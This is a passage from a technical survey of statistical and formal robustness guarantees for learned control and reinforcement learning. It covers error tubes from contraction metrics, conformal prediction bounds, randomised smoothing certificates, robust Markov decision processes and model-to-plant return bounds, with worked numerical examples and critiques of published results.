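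Harapanahalli and colleagues needed to split the drone's state region into only 100 parts, because they trained the networks to make the bounds tight and divided the region along just two of its ten variables. Each part required 1,024 matrix checks. That number would grow to about a million with 20 state variables, a billion with 30, and 10³⁰ for a world model with a latent state of 100 numbers. Direct parameterisations avoid this growth because XᵀX + εI is positive definite in any dimension, but at that size their proofs cover only the network, not the plant.

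## Tracking bounds estimated from samples

Preciado could bound his model's error at every state because he had the true equations. When the plant is unknown, a designer has only measurements, and the problem becomes circular because the model error depends on which states the plant visits, which in turn depend on the error.

### A tube wide enough for its own errors

Suppose that at distance r from the planned path, the model error is at most e₀ + Lr. Here e₀ is the error on the path itself, and L limits how fast the error grows away from it. Let κ = √(m₂/m₁), the metric's overshoot factor. By the tracking theorem, a disturbance of size d keeps a plant that starts on the path less than κd/λ away from it. If the plant stays within r, the model error is at most e₀ + Lr, so the tracking error is below κ(e₀ + Lr)/λ. This conclusion agrees with the assumption if

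κ(e₀ + Lr)/λ ≤ r,

and the smallest radius that satisfies it is

r = κe₀/(λ − κL).

The denominator is the reduced contraction rate that Tsukamoto and colleagues derived for errors that grow with distance, so such a radius exists only if κL is less than λ. As with the LAG-ROS tubes, the proof does not have to assume that the plant stays inside.

With λ = 1 per second, κ = 3, e₀ = 0.02 and L = 0.2, ignoring L gives a radius of 0.06. But at that distance the model error can reach 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.032, which allows a tracking error of 3 × 0.032 = 0.096. The model error can be larger still at 0.096, so the radius must be corrected again, and repeated corrections converge to 0.06/(1 − 0.6) = 0.15. Raising L to 0.3 quadruples the radius to 0.6. With L = 0.4 the corrections grow without limit, so the formula gives no fixed radius. The plant may still behave well, because the formula assumes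 the worst case throughout. Over a short run, the bound that grows with time can also be small enough to use.

### Planning near the data

*Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) presents a planner based on this calculation. If the model's error is eᵢ at a training point (a state together with an action), its error at distance s from that point is at most eᵢ + Ls. The local bound is the lowest such value over all training points. The trusted domain is the set of all states and actions within a chosen distance of some training point. If that distance is too small, the domain splits into regions that the robot cannot travel between, and if it is too large, the domain includes states and actions for which the model is inaccurate.

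L is the steepest slope of the model error anywhere in the domain, so it cannot be determined with certainty from a finite sample. Chou and colleagues measure the slope between random pairs of points and record the steepest in each batch of pairs. Extreme value theory predicts that these maxima approximately follow a Weibull distribution with an upper end point. They fit this distribution, test the fit, and add a margin to the end point so that the estimate is at least L with a probability of 97.5%. They estimate the metric's bounds and check the contraction condition in the same way. If five such estimates all have to be right, multiplying their probabilities gives 88%. Even this figure depends on the fit, which can look excellent when the samples have missed the steepest slope. If the model error has a steep step in one-millionth of the domain, 10,000 samples will probably all miss it.

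Training the model and the metric together tended to produce a valid metric for a very inaccurate model. Chou and colleagues therefore fit the model first, penalising steep changes in its error, and then train the metric to make λ − κL large. The planner grows a tree of possible paths by trying random actions. It computes the tube along each new branch and discards any branch whose tube touches an obstacle or leaves the trusted domain.

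They tested the method in simulation on a car with four state variables, a drone with six, and a rope with 22. In the rope task, the robot had to steer the rope's tail by moving the rope's head. The table shows how many runs left the computed tube with the full method and with each of four simplified planners.

| Error bound used by the planner | Car, 50 tasks | Drone, 65 tasks | Rope, 10 tasks |
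|---|---|---|---|
| Local bound, inside the trusted domain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error, inside the domain | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error, inside the domain | 0, but no plan for 19 tasks | No plan for any task | 6 |
| Largest training error, domain ignored | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Local bound, domain ignored | 43 | 65 | 9 |

The bound based on the largest training error was larger than necessary for the drone and too small for the rope. The local bound failed outside the domain because the estimate of L was valid only inside it. In the rope runs that used the average or largest training error, model error pushed the rope out of the domain. The learned controller then applied large inputs to bring it back, and the rope became unstable.

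With the constants that Chou and colleagues report, the guarantees cover only runs short enough for the tube to remain narrow. For the drone, λ is 0.09, κ is about 7.3 and L is 0.007, so κL is 0.05, which is below λ. But model error also depends on the action, and the feedback may change the action by up to 1.96 times the tracking error. This replaces κL by κL(1 + 1.96) = 0.15, which exceeds λ, so no fixed radius exists and the tube widens by at least 6% per second. For the rope, the formula gives a fixed radius of at least 0.52, five times the largest tracking error that the planner allows. Ten rope runs had no violations, but so few runs are compatible with a violation rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

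### Policies from a fixed data set

*Learning Contraction Policies from Offline Data* (Rezazadeh, Kia and colleagues, 2021) uses a fitted model to train a policy rather than to plan paths. At each recorded state x, the algorithm adds a small random displacement and passes both the original and the displaced state through the policy and the model. One loss term trains the policy and a metric so that the two predicted states are closer together, under that metric, than the two starting states. A second term trains the policy to reach the goal.

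Their theorem gives a condition under which contraction carries over from the model to the plant. It bounds the model error everywhere by the largest error on the data plus L times D, where D is the greatest distance from any permitted state and action to the nearest data point. If the largest error on the data is 0.001, L = 0.1 and D = 0.5, the bound is 0.051, of which 0.05 comes from gaps in the data. The theorem assumes that L is known, along with Lipschitz constants for the model, the policy, the metric and the contraction measure. Rezazadeh and colleagues suggest estimating L by fitting the same kind of extreme value distribution.

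The theorem also defines contraction as an average over random displacements, which is weaker than the usual definition. Suppose one step multiplies gaps in the first state variable by 0.2 and gaps in the second by 1.2. A displacement in a random direction becomes 21% shorter on average, so the loop meets the theorem's definition even though gaps in the second variable grow by 20% at every step. A robot that drifts in that direction fails to track its path.

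In simulation, the contraction term made policies more tolerant of poor models. The table shows the root-mean-square tracking error of a drone with ten state variables, averaged over 256 starting states. A dash means the method did not produce a controller that stabilised the drone well enough.

| Model's test loss (× 10⁻⁵) | With contraction term | Without it | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
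| 8.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 11.4 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 15.8 | 2.9 | 5.4 | – |
| 26.4 | 3.6 | – | – |

On a double pendulum, the policy reached the goal under the model but had a small position error under the true dynamics. Similarly, an inaccurate model made the cart settle at 1.2 instead of 1.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses ranks instead of Lipschitz constants. Suppose a robot has completed N runs, each with a score such as the largest model error during the run, and will make one more. The N + 1 scores are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, as when the runs are independent and take place under the same conditions. If the scores are exchangeable and there are no ties, the next score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N + 1, so it is no larger than the j-th smallest of the first N with probability j/(N + 1).

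With 19 runs, the largest score bounds the next run's score with probability 19/20, or 95%. With 99 runs, the 95th smallest score gives a 95% bound. In general, for N runs and a miss probability α, the bound is the jth smallest score, where j is (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up. With fewer than 19 runs, no finite 95% bound is available. The argument works for any network and any distribution of errors.

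When each run is scored by its largest error, the bound covers all its steps at once. If each step had its own 95% bound instead, nearly every 100-step run could break at least one of them. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) applies this single-score method to a latent world model, scoring each held-out trajectory by its largest normalised error over all pose coordinates and prediction steps.

### Contraction under a conformal bound

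Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, put a conformal bound into the tracking theorem. Their plant is

dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)u + ζ(x, u),

where f and B are known and ζ is not. A network predicts ζ, and the controller cancels the part of the prediction that the inputs can reach. The score of a calibration run is the largest remaining error during the run. If s is the conformal bound on this score, a plant that starts on its reference stays within κs/λ of it with a probability of at least 1 − α.

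Scoring closed-loop runs deals with the circular problem described at the start of this section. The calibration runs use the same controller as later runs, so their scores already include the model error at the states where that error pushes the plant.

The paper also introduces the probabilistically robust control invariant (PRCI) tube, a set around the reference. If the plant starts inside the tube, it stays inside for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α. A planner can keep the whole tube away from obstacles. But planning with the tube changes the references the robot follows, so new runs may no longer be exchangeable with the calibration runs. Wei and colleagues suggest using half of the calibration data to set the tube and the other half to calibrate again. If the second bound is larger than the first, the plans have left too little room.

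They calibrated on 540 simulated runs of a system with three state variables, aiming to keep 95% of runs inside the tube. Of 245 test runs, 96.7% stayed inside. All ten runs of a simulated aircraft with six state variables also stayed inside, but there would be a 60% chance of that even if the true failure rate were 5%, and an 11% chance if it were 20%. The calibration requires the value of ζ along every run, which a simulator supplies exactly but which has to be estimated from noisy measurements of acceleration on a real robot.

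The metric in this method must be valid for f and B everywhere. D'Silva and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems*, drop that requirement, so the metric and controller can be networks that violate the contraction inequality in places. If v is the distance to the reference under the learned metric, then

v(t+1) ≤ λv(t) + violation(t) + noise(t),

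where λ is now a contraction factor below 1. The violation is the amount by which the contraction inequality fails at that step. The score adds up violations and noise over the run, with discounting by powers of λ, and conformal prediction bounds the total. The noise can have any distribution with mean zero, even an unbounded one, but f must still be known. Simulations with a car and flights with a small Crazyflie drone met the desired probability. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, use closed-loop scores with Lyapunov functions instead, without assuming known dynamics, and obtain stability guarantees for runs of finite length.

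### What the 95% refers to

The basic conformal guarantee averages over both the draw of the calibration runs and the next run. For a particular calibration set, the true success rate may be lower than 95%. If the bound is the largest of 19 scores, the success rate is below 90% whenever all 19 scores fall in the lowest 90% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%.

A stricter guarantee uses separate probabilities for the calibration data and for future runs. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, at least a fraction 1 − α of future runs stay within the bound. If 1 − δ and 1 − α are both 95% and the bound is the largest score, this takes 59 calibration runs instead of 19. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) also gives a guarantee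 for the particular policy that a designer deploys, but the guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the amount of data grows.

The 88% probability for the trusted domain applies only to the draw of samples. Every planned run stays in its tube if the estimated constants are right, but every run may fail if they are wrong.

The percentage of states that meet a condition can differ from the percentage of runs that are safe. Singh and colleagues' final models met their condition at 99% or more of held-out states, but this does not imply that 99% of flights are safe, because the failing states could form a thin ring around the goal that every flight has to cross. A bound that holds for a given percentage of runs can still be unreliable for a particular starting point. If 5% of runs begin in one corner of a room, a valid 95% bound may fail every time the robot starts there.

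### When the policy or the environment changes

If the cart stays within 1 of the mark in every calibration run, the neglected term 0.05x³ from the first section gives scores of at most 0.05. Under a new policy that takes the cart to x = 2, the model error reaches 0.4 and the bound fails on every run. A change in the wind can also make the bound fail, even if the policy stays the same.

One remedy is to calibrate separately in different regions of the state space. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) does this to account for states that MPC visits more or less often than they appear in the original data. This assumes that the distribution of errors at a given state stays the same, which is reasonable if only the policy changes, but not if the wind changes.

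Weighted conformal prediction gives calibration scores more influence if they come from conditions like the new ones. Each score gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the unknown new score gets weight 1 and counts as infinite. The 95% bound is the smallest value such that the scores up to it carry 95% of the total weight. If W is the sum of the wᵢ, the bound holds with a probability of at least

1 − α − Σ dᵢwᵢ/(W + 1),

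where dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when score i and the new score trade places. Under exchangeability, every dᵢ is zero.

D'Silva and Tsukamoto use weights because an optimiser chooses the references at deployment, whereas the calibration references were random. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) uses weights to let a robot leave the trusted domain temporarily. These weights fall exponentially with the distance between a calibration point and the planned state and action. If 100 calibration points each have weight 0.1, the infinite score, which has weight 1, makes up 1/11, or 9%, of the total. This is more than 5%, so no finite 95% bound exists. The method becomes more cautious as data become sparse. In simulations of a car and of a drone with 12 state variables, it was safer than planners with a fixed error bound or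 no error bound, especially away from the data.

The theorem is harder to use because it adds up the miss probabilities of all the steps in a plan. A 20-step plan at 95% allows each step a miss probability of 0.25%, which requires calibration points with a total weight of 399. The theorem also subtracts the dᵢ terms and a further term for the width of the tube. Computing the dᵢ requires knowing the plant's errors where there are no data. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the error varies smoothly and that the calibration data are independent of the states visited. The second assumption is doubtful if the robot also calibrates on data from its current run.

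When only the policy changes, a designer can use the known difference between the policies to choose the weights in advance. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such weights are difficult to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces, which has limited the practical use of these methods. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers* instead widens the old bound at each policy update. This requires a limit on how much the new policy can change the score of a run from the same start, so the designer needs some prior knowledge of how sensitive the plant is.

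Other methods recalibrate during the run. The controller in *Neural Barriers* (2026) clears its calibration set each time it updates its model, then refills it with new measurements that the model has not trained on. This keeps old errors out of the bound, but the controller has few scores to calibrate with just after an update. The next errors may also still differ from the latest ones.

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how the errors change. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies it to learned safety filters, which override a policy's unsafe actions. With a target of 5% and a learning rate of 0.01, the rule is

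α(t+1) = α(t) + 0.01(0.05 − miss(t)),

where miss(t) is 1 if the error exceeded the bound at step t and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers α and widens the next bound. Summing the rule over 1,000 steps, starting from α = 0.05, shows that at most 56 of them can be misses, whatever the environment does. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) extends this type of long-run guarantee to predictions several steps ahead, for models that adapt in continuous time.

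But as with regret, misses can still cluster even when the long-run average is good. In a sudden gust, the cart's bound could fail six times in a row, which lowers α from 0.05 to below zero. The bound then becomes infinite, so the next step cannot count as a miss, but the planner has no finite tube to keep away from the obstacles.

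## Robustness guarantees for agents trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, often called an agent, by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). The return is the discounted total R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + ⋯, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

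Robustness guarantees for such agents differ in what they allow to vary and in what they bound.

| What may vary | Method | What is bounded |
|---|---|---|
| The observation at one step | Bounds on a network's output over a set of inputs | The chosen action or its estimated value |
| The observations or actions during a run | Randomised smoothing | Expected return |
| The transition dynamics, within a known set | Robust Markov decision process | Expected return |
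| The transition dynamics, because a world model is inaccurate | Simulation lemma and its extensions | Gap in return between model and plant |
| The starting state and the actions | Value functions for many rewards | The path |
| The starting state | A contraction metric used as the reward | The path |

Most of the work concerns return, which is a weak substitute for tracking error.

### Equal returns on different paths

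Suppose the cart must stay at the mark for 100 steps and receives a reward of 1/(1 + e²) at each step, where e is its distance from the mark. If a sensor bias holds it at e = 0.1, its total reward is 100/1.01 = 99.01. If it stays exactly at the mark except for one step, when a push moves it 10 units away, its total is 99 + 1/101, which is also 99.01. A certificate that the total is at least 99 therefore allows an error of any size at one step, because the reward lies between 0 and 1 and a single step can lower the total by at most 1.

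A cost that grows with the error is more informative. If the undiscounted sum of e² is at most 1, no single error can exceed 1. With discounting, the limit on each error loosens over time. At γ = 0.99, a bound of 1 on the discounted sum allows an error of 12 at step 500.

### Bounding one decision

Many agents choose actions with a Q-function, which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes CARRL (Lütjens et al., 2020), an early method for protecting this choice against errors in the observed state. CARRL assumes that the true state lies within a distance ε of the observed one. It uses bound propagation, which verifiers also use to prove contraction, to compute a lower bound on each action's Q-value over all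 states within that distance. The agent then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

Suppose a robot near a ledge has a position sensor that may be off by 0.2 metres. At the measured position, the network estimates a return of 9 for driving on and 7 for stopping. Over all positions within 0.2 metres, the lower limit on the estimate is 2 for driving on and 6 for stopping, so the robot chooses the higher limit and stops. These limits are rigorous, but they bound the network's estimate rather than the actual return. If the network overestimates the return from stopping, the limit of 6 is too high as well.

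### Randomised smoothing

Bound propagation gives loose bounds for large networks and does not by itself cover a whole run. Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. The method comes from classification. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 how to certify the prediction a classifier makes most often when its input is noisy.

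Suppose the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every component of its observation, and that it then stops with probability p. An attacker or a faulty sensor shifts the observation by a vector δ of length τ. To find out how far p can fall, consider the set S of noisy observations at which the agent stops. The shift multiplies the probability density at each point by a factor that increases with z, the point's position along the direction of δ. The probability of S therefore falls most if S contains the points with the smallest z, that is, if S is a half-space z ≤ c. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma.) Before the shift, z has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so c = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After the shift the mean is τ, and the probability of stopping is at least

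Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ).

*CROP* (2021) applies this idea to Q-values scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged over the noise. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averaged values of the best and second-best actions. The formula limits how far a shift can lower q₁ and raise q₂, so the agent's choice stays the same for every shift shorter than (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.5, this bound is 0.042.

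In a run of many steps, the attacker can adapt each shift to what has happened so far, and the noise plus the shifts no longer has a Gaussian distribution. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Kumar, Levine and Feizi, solved this problem. They proved that no adaptive attacker does more damage than one who spends the whole budget in one direction at the first step. The formula therefore holds for any outcome of a run, provided that

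√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + ⋯ + ‖δ_T‖²) ≤ τ.

To bound the expected return, a designer records the returns of many noisy runs, estimates the probability of exceeding each recorded value, subtracts a margin for sampling error, applies the formula and adds up the results. If a robot earns 1 for finishing a task and 0 for failing, the expected return is its success rate. If it finishes 91.4% of 10,000 runs, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.4 percentage points, so p is at least 90%. With σ = 0.2, the guaranteed success rate falls to 78% for τ = 0.1, 61% for τ = 0.2 and 24% for τ = 0.4.

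These budgets cover the whole run. A constant sensor bias of 0.01 is a twentieth of the noise that the agent adds, but over 1,000 steps it adds up to 0.01 × √1,000 = 0.32 and leaves a guarantee of 38%. The method therefore suits short attacks better than the persistent errors of a badly calibrated sensor.

The guarantee also applies only to the agent that acts on noisy observations. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, point out that this agent's certified return is much lower than the ordinary return of the same agent without noise, and that it drops quickly to zero as the perturbation grows. Their method, CAMP, trains two networks to raise the certified return. The first learns Q-values in the usual way. The second imitates the first network's choices, with an extra loss term that enlarges the perturbation each choice can withstand. In tasks with discrete actions,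 CAMP achieved up to twice the certified expected return of the baselines.

*CROP* can bound a percentile of the return instead of its mean, and its local version smooths each state separately to obtain an absolute lower bound on the return. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses convex optimisation to bound the mean return and also covers attacks on the agent's actions.

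Li, Panda and Xiang replace the mean by a risk-averse score,

(1/β) log E[exp(β × return)], with β < 0,

which penalises returns that vary between runs. With β = −0.05, the robot from the section on changing systems that scores 100 in nine runs and 0 in the tenth gets about 45, while one that always scores 90 still gets 90. In simulated control tasks and a machine replacement problem, agents trained to be risk-averse generally had higher certified bounds than agents trained on the mean, especially under large perturbations. Beyond a certain point, more risk aversion lowered the bounds because the policies became too cautious.

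### The worst case over a set of dynamics

All of these certificates assume that the plant itself stays the same. A robust Markov decision process allows the transition probabilities to vary. For each state and action, the designer specifies an uncertainty set U(s, a) of possible distributions over next states, and the agent plans for the worst of them:

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ min Σ P(s′)V(s′)],

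where the minimum is over all P in U(s, a) and the sum is over next states. This is the worst-case Bellman equation. Iyengar, as well as Nilim and El Ghaoui, published the theory in 2005. The right-hand side brings any two candidate functions V closer together by at least the factor γ, so repeated substitution converges to a unique solution. This is a contraction of value functions, and it does not imply that the plant's trajectories approach each other.

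Suppose the agent always takes the maximising action a, and let P be the plant's true dynamics. If P lies in the uncertainty set everywhere, then V(s) ≤ R(s, a) + γΣP(s′)V(s′). Applying the same inequality to V(s′) and to the states after it bounds V(s) by the expected discounted reward over the first t steps plus a remainder multiplied by γᵗ, which vanishes as t grows. V(s) is therefore a lower bound on the true expected return.

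Suppose a robot can take a long route with a reward of 6 or a short route with a reward of 10, but on the short route it may slip and get nothing. If the designer assumes that the probability of slipping is at most 30%, the short route has an expected reward of at least 7, so the robot takes it. On a wet floor where the robot slips 60% of the time, the expected reward is 4, which is less than both the guaranteed 7 and the 6 from the long route. The proof of the guarantee covers only the dynamics the designer assumed, in this case slip probabilities of up to 30%, so the bound of 7 doesn't apply on the wet floor.

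The set's shape matters as well as its size. The standard theory takes the worst case separately for every state and action, which keeps the calculation manageable but can make it too pessimistic. Even if one unknown friction coefficient applies everywhere, the calculation may combine a slippery floor in one place with a rough one in another. Sets that limit how much probability may move between states, but not how far, also suit physical plants poorly. If a model predicts that a cart will reach 1.20 and it reaches 1.21, the predicted and actual distributions have no state in common, so the error by this measure is the largest possible. A set for a robot should account for the distance between states.

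With a finite table of states, a computer can solve the equation almost exactly. Suppose that with a neural network V̂, the two sides of the equation differ by at most ε at every state. Because the right-hand side contracts by γ, the largest difference d between V̂ and the solution V satisfies d ≤ ε + γd, so d is at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 10, a tenth of the greatest possible return. Like the imitation error in the tracking theorems, ε is a maximum over all states. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) note in *Deep SPI* that methods for learning from fixed data often rely on robust decision processes and need error bounds for every state and action, which is impractical with high-dimensional observations.

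### From the world model's return to the plant's

An agent trained in a world model collects its rewards from predicted transitions. The simulation lemma limits how far its return on the plant can differ from the return in the model. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both, and that for every state and action, the model's and the plant's probabilities of any event differ by at most ε. For a fixed policy, let V be the value function on the plant and V̂ the one in the model. At each state,

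V − V̂ = γ[P(V − V̂) + (P − P̂)V̂],

where PV is short for the expected value of V at the next state. The first term in the brackets is at most Δ, the largest gap between V and V̂ at any state. The second is at most ε/(1 − γ), because V̂ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) and only a fraction ε of the probability is in the wrong place. So Δ ≤ γΔ + γε/(1 − γ), which gives

Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.99 the factor is 0.99/0.0001 = 9,900. Since the return cannot exceed 100, the bound is useful only if ε is below about 1%. Roughly, one factor of 100 arises because the model can be wrong at each of about 100 steps that matter, and the other because each error can affect all later rewards.

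The bound can be close to the actual gap between the model's return and the true return. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while it stands and nothing after a fall. The model predicts that it will never fall, but in reality it falls with probability 0.1% per step. The model's return is 100 and the true return is 91, a gap of 9, while the lemma allows 9.9. If the agent picks the policy with the highest return in the model, its loss relative to the best policy on the plant can be up to twice the bound, because the model may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one.

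Contraction improves the result. Suppose the model's prediction is at most ε away from the true next state, the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the model's closed loop multiplies gaps by at most ρ per step. Two trajectories that start a distance d apart then differ in return by at most d(1 + γρ + γ²ρ² + ⋯) = d/(1 − γρ). This replaces the factor 1/(1 − γ) for the damage done by one error, and the bound becomes

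Δ ≤ γε/[(1 − γ)(1 − γρ)].

With ρ = 1 the factor is again 9,900, but with ρ = 0.5 it is 196.

### Small policy updates

Both versions of the lemma require the model to be accurate everywhere, which is unrealistic when the data come from an agent's own experience. Delgrange and colleagues describe a world model that assigns a reward of 20 to a region where the true rewards are negative. The old policy rarely visited this region, so the error barely affects the training loss, but a new policy optimised in the model goes straight to it.

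Their solution is to keep each new policy close to the one that collected the data. Let D be the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between the new and old probabilities of an action. A sequence of t actions is then at most Dᵗ times as likely under the new policy as under the old one. The discounted sum of these factors is finite if γD < 1, so a region that the old policy rarely visits cannot dominate the new policy's return. The gap between the new policy's return on the plant and its return in the model is at most

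N(L_R/γ + K L_P)/(1/D − γ).

Here N is the average length of a run under the old policy, and L_R and L_P are the model's average errors in reward and next state on that policy's data. K limits how steeply the model's value function can change. It has the same form as in the contraction argument, K_R/(1 − γK_P), where K_P is the factor by which the model's closed loop multiplies gaps between states.

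The theorem assumes that every run eventually ends, that γ exceeds ½, and that K_P and D are both less than 1/γ. At γ = 0.99, no action's probability may rise by more than about 1% of its current value in one update, so raising a probability from 1% to 50% takes at least 390 updates. A policy that draws its actions from an ordinary Gaussian distribution violates this limit as soon as its mean moves, because the ratio of new to old probability density grows without bound in the tails. The theory therefore requires a bounded range of actions.

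A second theorem shows that the true gain from an update is at least the gain the model predicts minus an error term, in which 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) replaces the fraction above. With D = 1.005, this sum is 299. If runs last 1,000 steps on average, a combined loss L_R/γ + K L_P of only 0.00001 gives an error term of 3, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the predicted gain is more than 3.

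The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, does not enforce the limit on D. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that removes the incentive to move an action's probability ratio outside a set range but does not prevent it. That range is usually 10% or 20% either way, far wider than the theorem's 1%. DeepSPI includes the model's errors in the same clipped objective to keep training of the shared image encoder from changing the policy too much.

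In a small maze built to mislead the encoder, PPO mapped two similar-looking situations that required different actions to the same latent state and scored about 4.8, while DeepSPI kept them apart and scored about 8. On 57 Atari games with randomly repeated actions, DeepSPI did better overall than both PPO and a version of PPO with the same model losses added outside the clipping. In these tests, the policy learned from real game steps. When Delgrange and colleagues instead trained the policy on trajectories imagined by the world model, the case the improvement theorem addresses, it learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score fell below the baselines.

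### Value functions as tests of stability

The results so far use properties of the dynamics to draw conclusions about rewards. Pfrommer and colleagues instead use rewards to draw conclusions about paths. They consider a class of reward functions rich enough that for any two states, some reward in the class differs between them by an amount comparable to their distance. For a plant with d state variables, the d coordinates are enough. They prove that a closed loop with a Lipschitz policy has nominal incremental input-to-state stability, with gaps that fade fast enough to have a finite sum, exactly when the value functions for all these rewards satisfy a regularity condition. V must change by a limited amount when the starting state changes, and Q by a limited amount when one action changes. These limits must hold for every weighting of the time steps with a finite total, and must become tighter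 as the weight moves to later steps.

One direction follows from the previous derivation. If the gap between trajectories shrinks as Cρᵗ and the reward has Lipschitz constant 1, the values of two starting states a distance d apart differ by at most Cd/(1 − γρ). For the other direction, we put almost all the weight on step t and choose the reward that best separates the two trajectories at that step. The difference in value is then roughly a multiple of the gap at step t, so if the differences in value shrink as t grows, the gap does too.

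A single trained value function is much weaker evidence. Consider the closed loop

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t), x₂(t+1) = 1.2x₂(t)

with reward −|x₁|. Its value function, −|x₁|/(1 − 0.5γ), is perfectly regular, while x₂ diverges. Discounting can hide instability even when the reward depends on the right variable. For x(t+1) = 1.005x(t) with reward x and γ = 0.99, the value function is 198x. Its slope is finite, yet gaps grow twelvefold in 500 steps. Pfrommer and colleagues' result for a fixed discount factor reflects this, because it guarantees only that gaps grow no faster than γ⁻ᵗ when the rewards are Lipschitz, or about 1% per step here.

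Errors can also cancel. Under x(t+1) = −x(t) with reward x, the rewards sum to zero over any even number of steps, so the value function is flat even though the trajectories never converge. A trained network only approximates the value function, and a smooth network may not reproduce a sharp change in the true function, such as the one at the dividing line in the rotation example.

Control engineers use a value function as a Lyapunov function when the undiscounted cost is positive everywhere except at the target and the total cost is suitably bounded. This proves stability around the target, but not incremental stability.

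### A contraction metric as the reward

A designer who wants good tracking can also choose the reward for that purpose. Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, use

R = 1/(1 + eᵀMe),

where e is the difference between the actual and reference states and M is a learned contraction metric. This is the reward from the example with two equal returns, except that M now weights the directions of the error. Their algorithm, CARL, has three parts:

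1. A network learns a dynamics model from recorded states, actions and velocities.
2. A second network learns M largely as in Sun and colleagues' method, but with the learned dynamics model in place of exact equations.
3. PPO trains the policy in a simulator to maximise R. The metric network stays fixed during several policy updates and then adapts to the new policy.

Sun and colleagues' method checks contraction only point by point, and many controllers may pass that check. CARL therefore searches for one that also has a small total error over time.

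Cho and colleagues prove that if some policy contracts under M, the policy with the highest possible return brings the tracking error to zero for any γ between 0 and 1. Exponential convergence requires more, namely

γ < e^(2λΔt) − 1,

where Δt is the time between actions and λ is the contracting policy's rate, measured by the cost 1 − R. Their target rate for the metric was 0.5 per second. At ten actions per second, γ would have to be below 0.105, and lower still for large errors, where R hardly changes. The experiments used 0.99. For that value to qualify, the rate would have to exceed 3.4 per second. The exponential guarantee therefore does not cover the agents they trained, and the asymptotic one assumes a perfect optimiser and a valid metric, neither of which training ensures.

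A third theorem uses conformal prediction to account for model error, but as stated it does not limit how far the robot strays. The theorem takes the square root of the summed squared tracking errors, divides it by the number of steps, and bounds the result. If the error stays at one metre for n steps, this result is √n/n, which goes to zero as n grows. Any bounded error therefore satisfies the bound in the long run.

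The experimental results are stronger. The table gives the area under the tracking error curve for four simulated systems, with each error divided by its starting value. Each figure is a mean over five training runs with a 95% confidence interval, and lower is better. The PPO baseline uses the same reward with M = I, so comparing it with CARL shows the effect of the learned metric.

| Method | Car (4 states) | Drone in a vertical plane (6) | Drone near the ground (6) | Drone (10) |
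|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARL | 1.07 ± 0.05 | 7.5 ± 0.8 | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 5.6 ± 1.4 |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 29.6 ± 6.4 | 2.6 ± 0.4 | 7.0 ± 1.7 |
| PPO | 1.56 ± 0.18 | 12.7 ± 3.8 | 2.6 ± 0.5 | 5.8 ± 1.1 |
| LQR | 9.6 ± 0.2 | 17.7 ± 0.8 | 5.7 ± 0.4 | 5.8 ± 1.0 |

The learned metric clearly helped the car and the drone that moves in a vertical plane. For the other two drones, the intervals of CARL and PPO overlap almost entirely.

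CARL was also less sensitive to a poor dynamics model. When the model's data came only from states near the reference trajectories, the car's error rose from 1.06 to 10.8 with Sun and colleagues' method, but only from 1.07 to 1.47 with CARL. The comparison favours CARL in that its policy is trained in a simulator with the true dynamics, so the faulty model affects it only through the metric.

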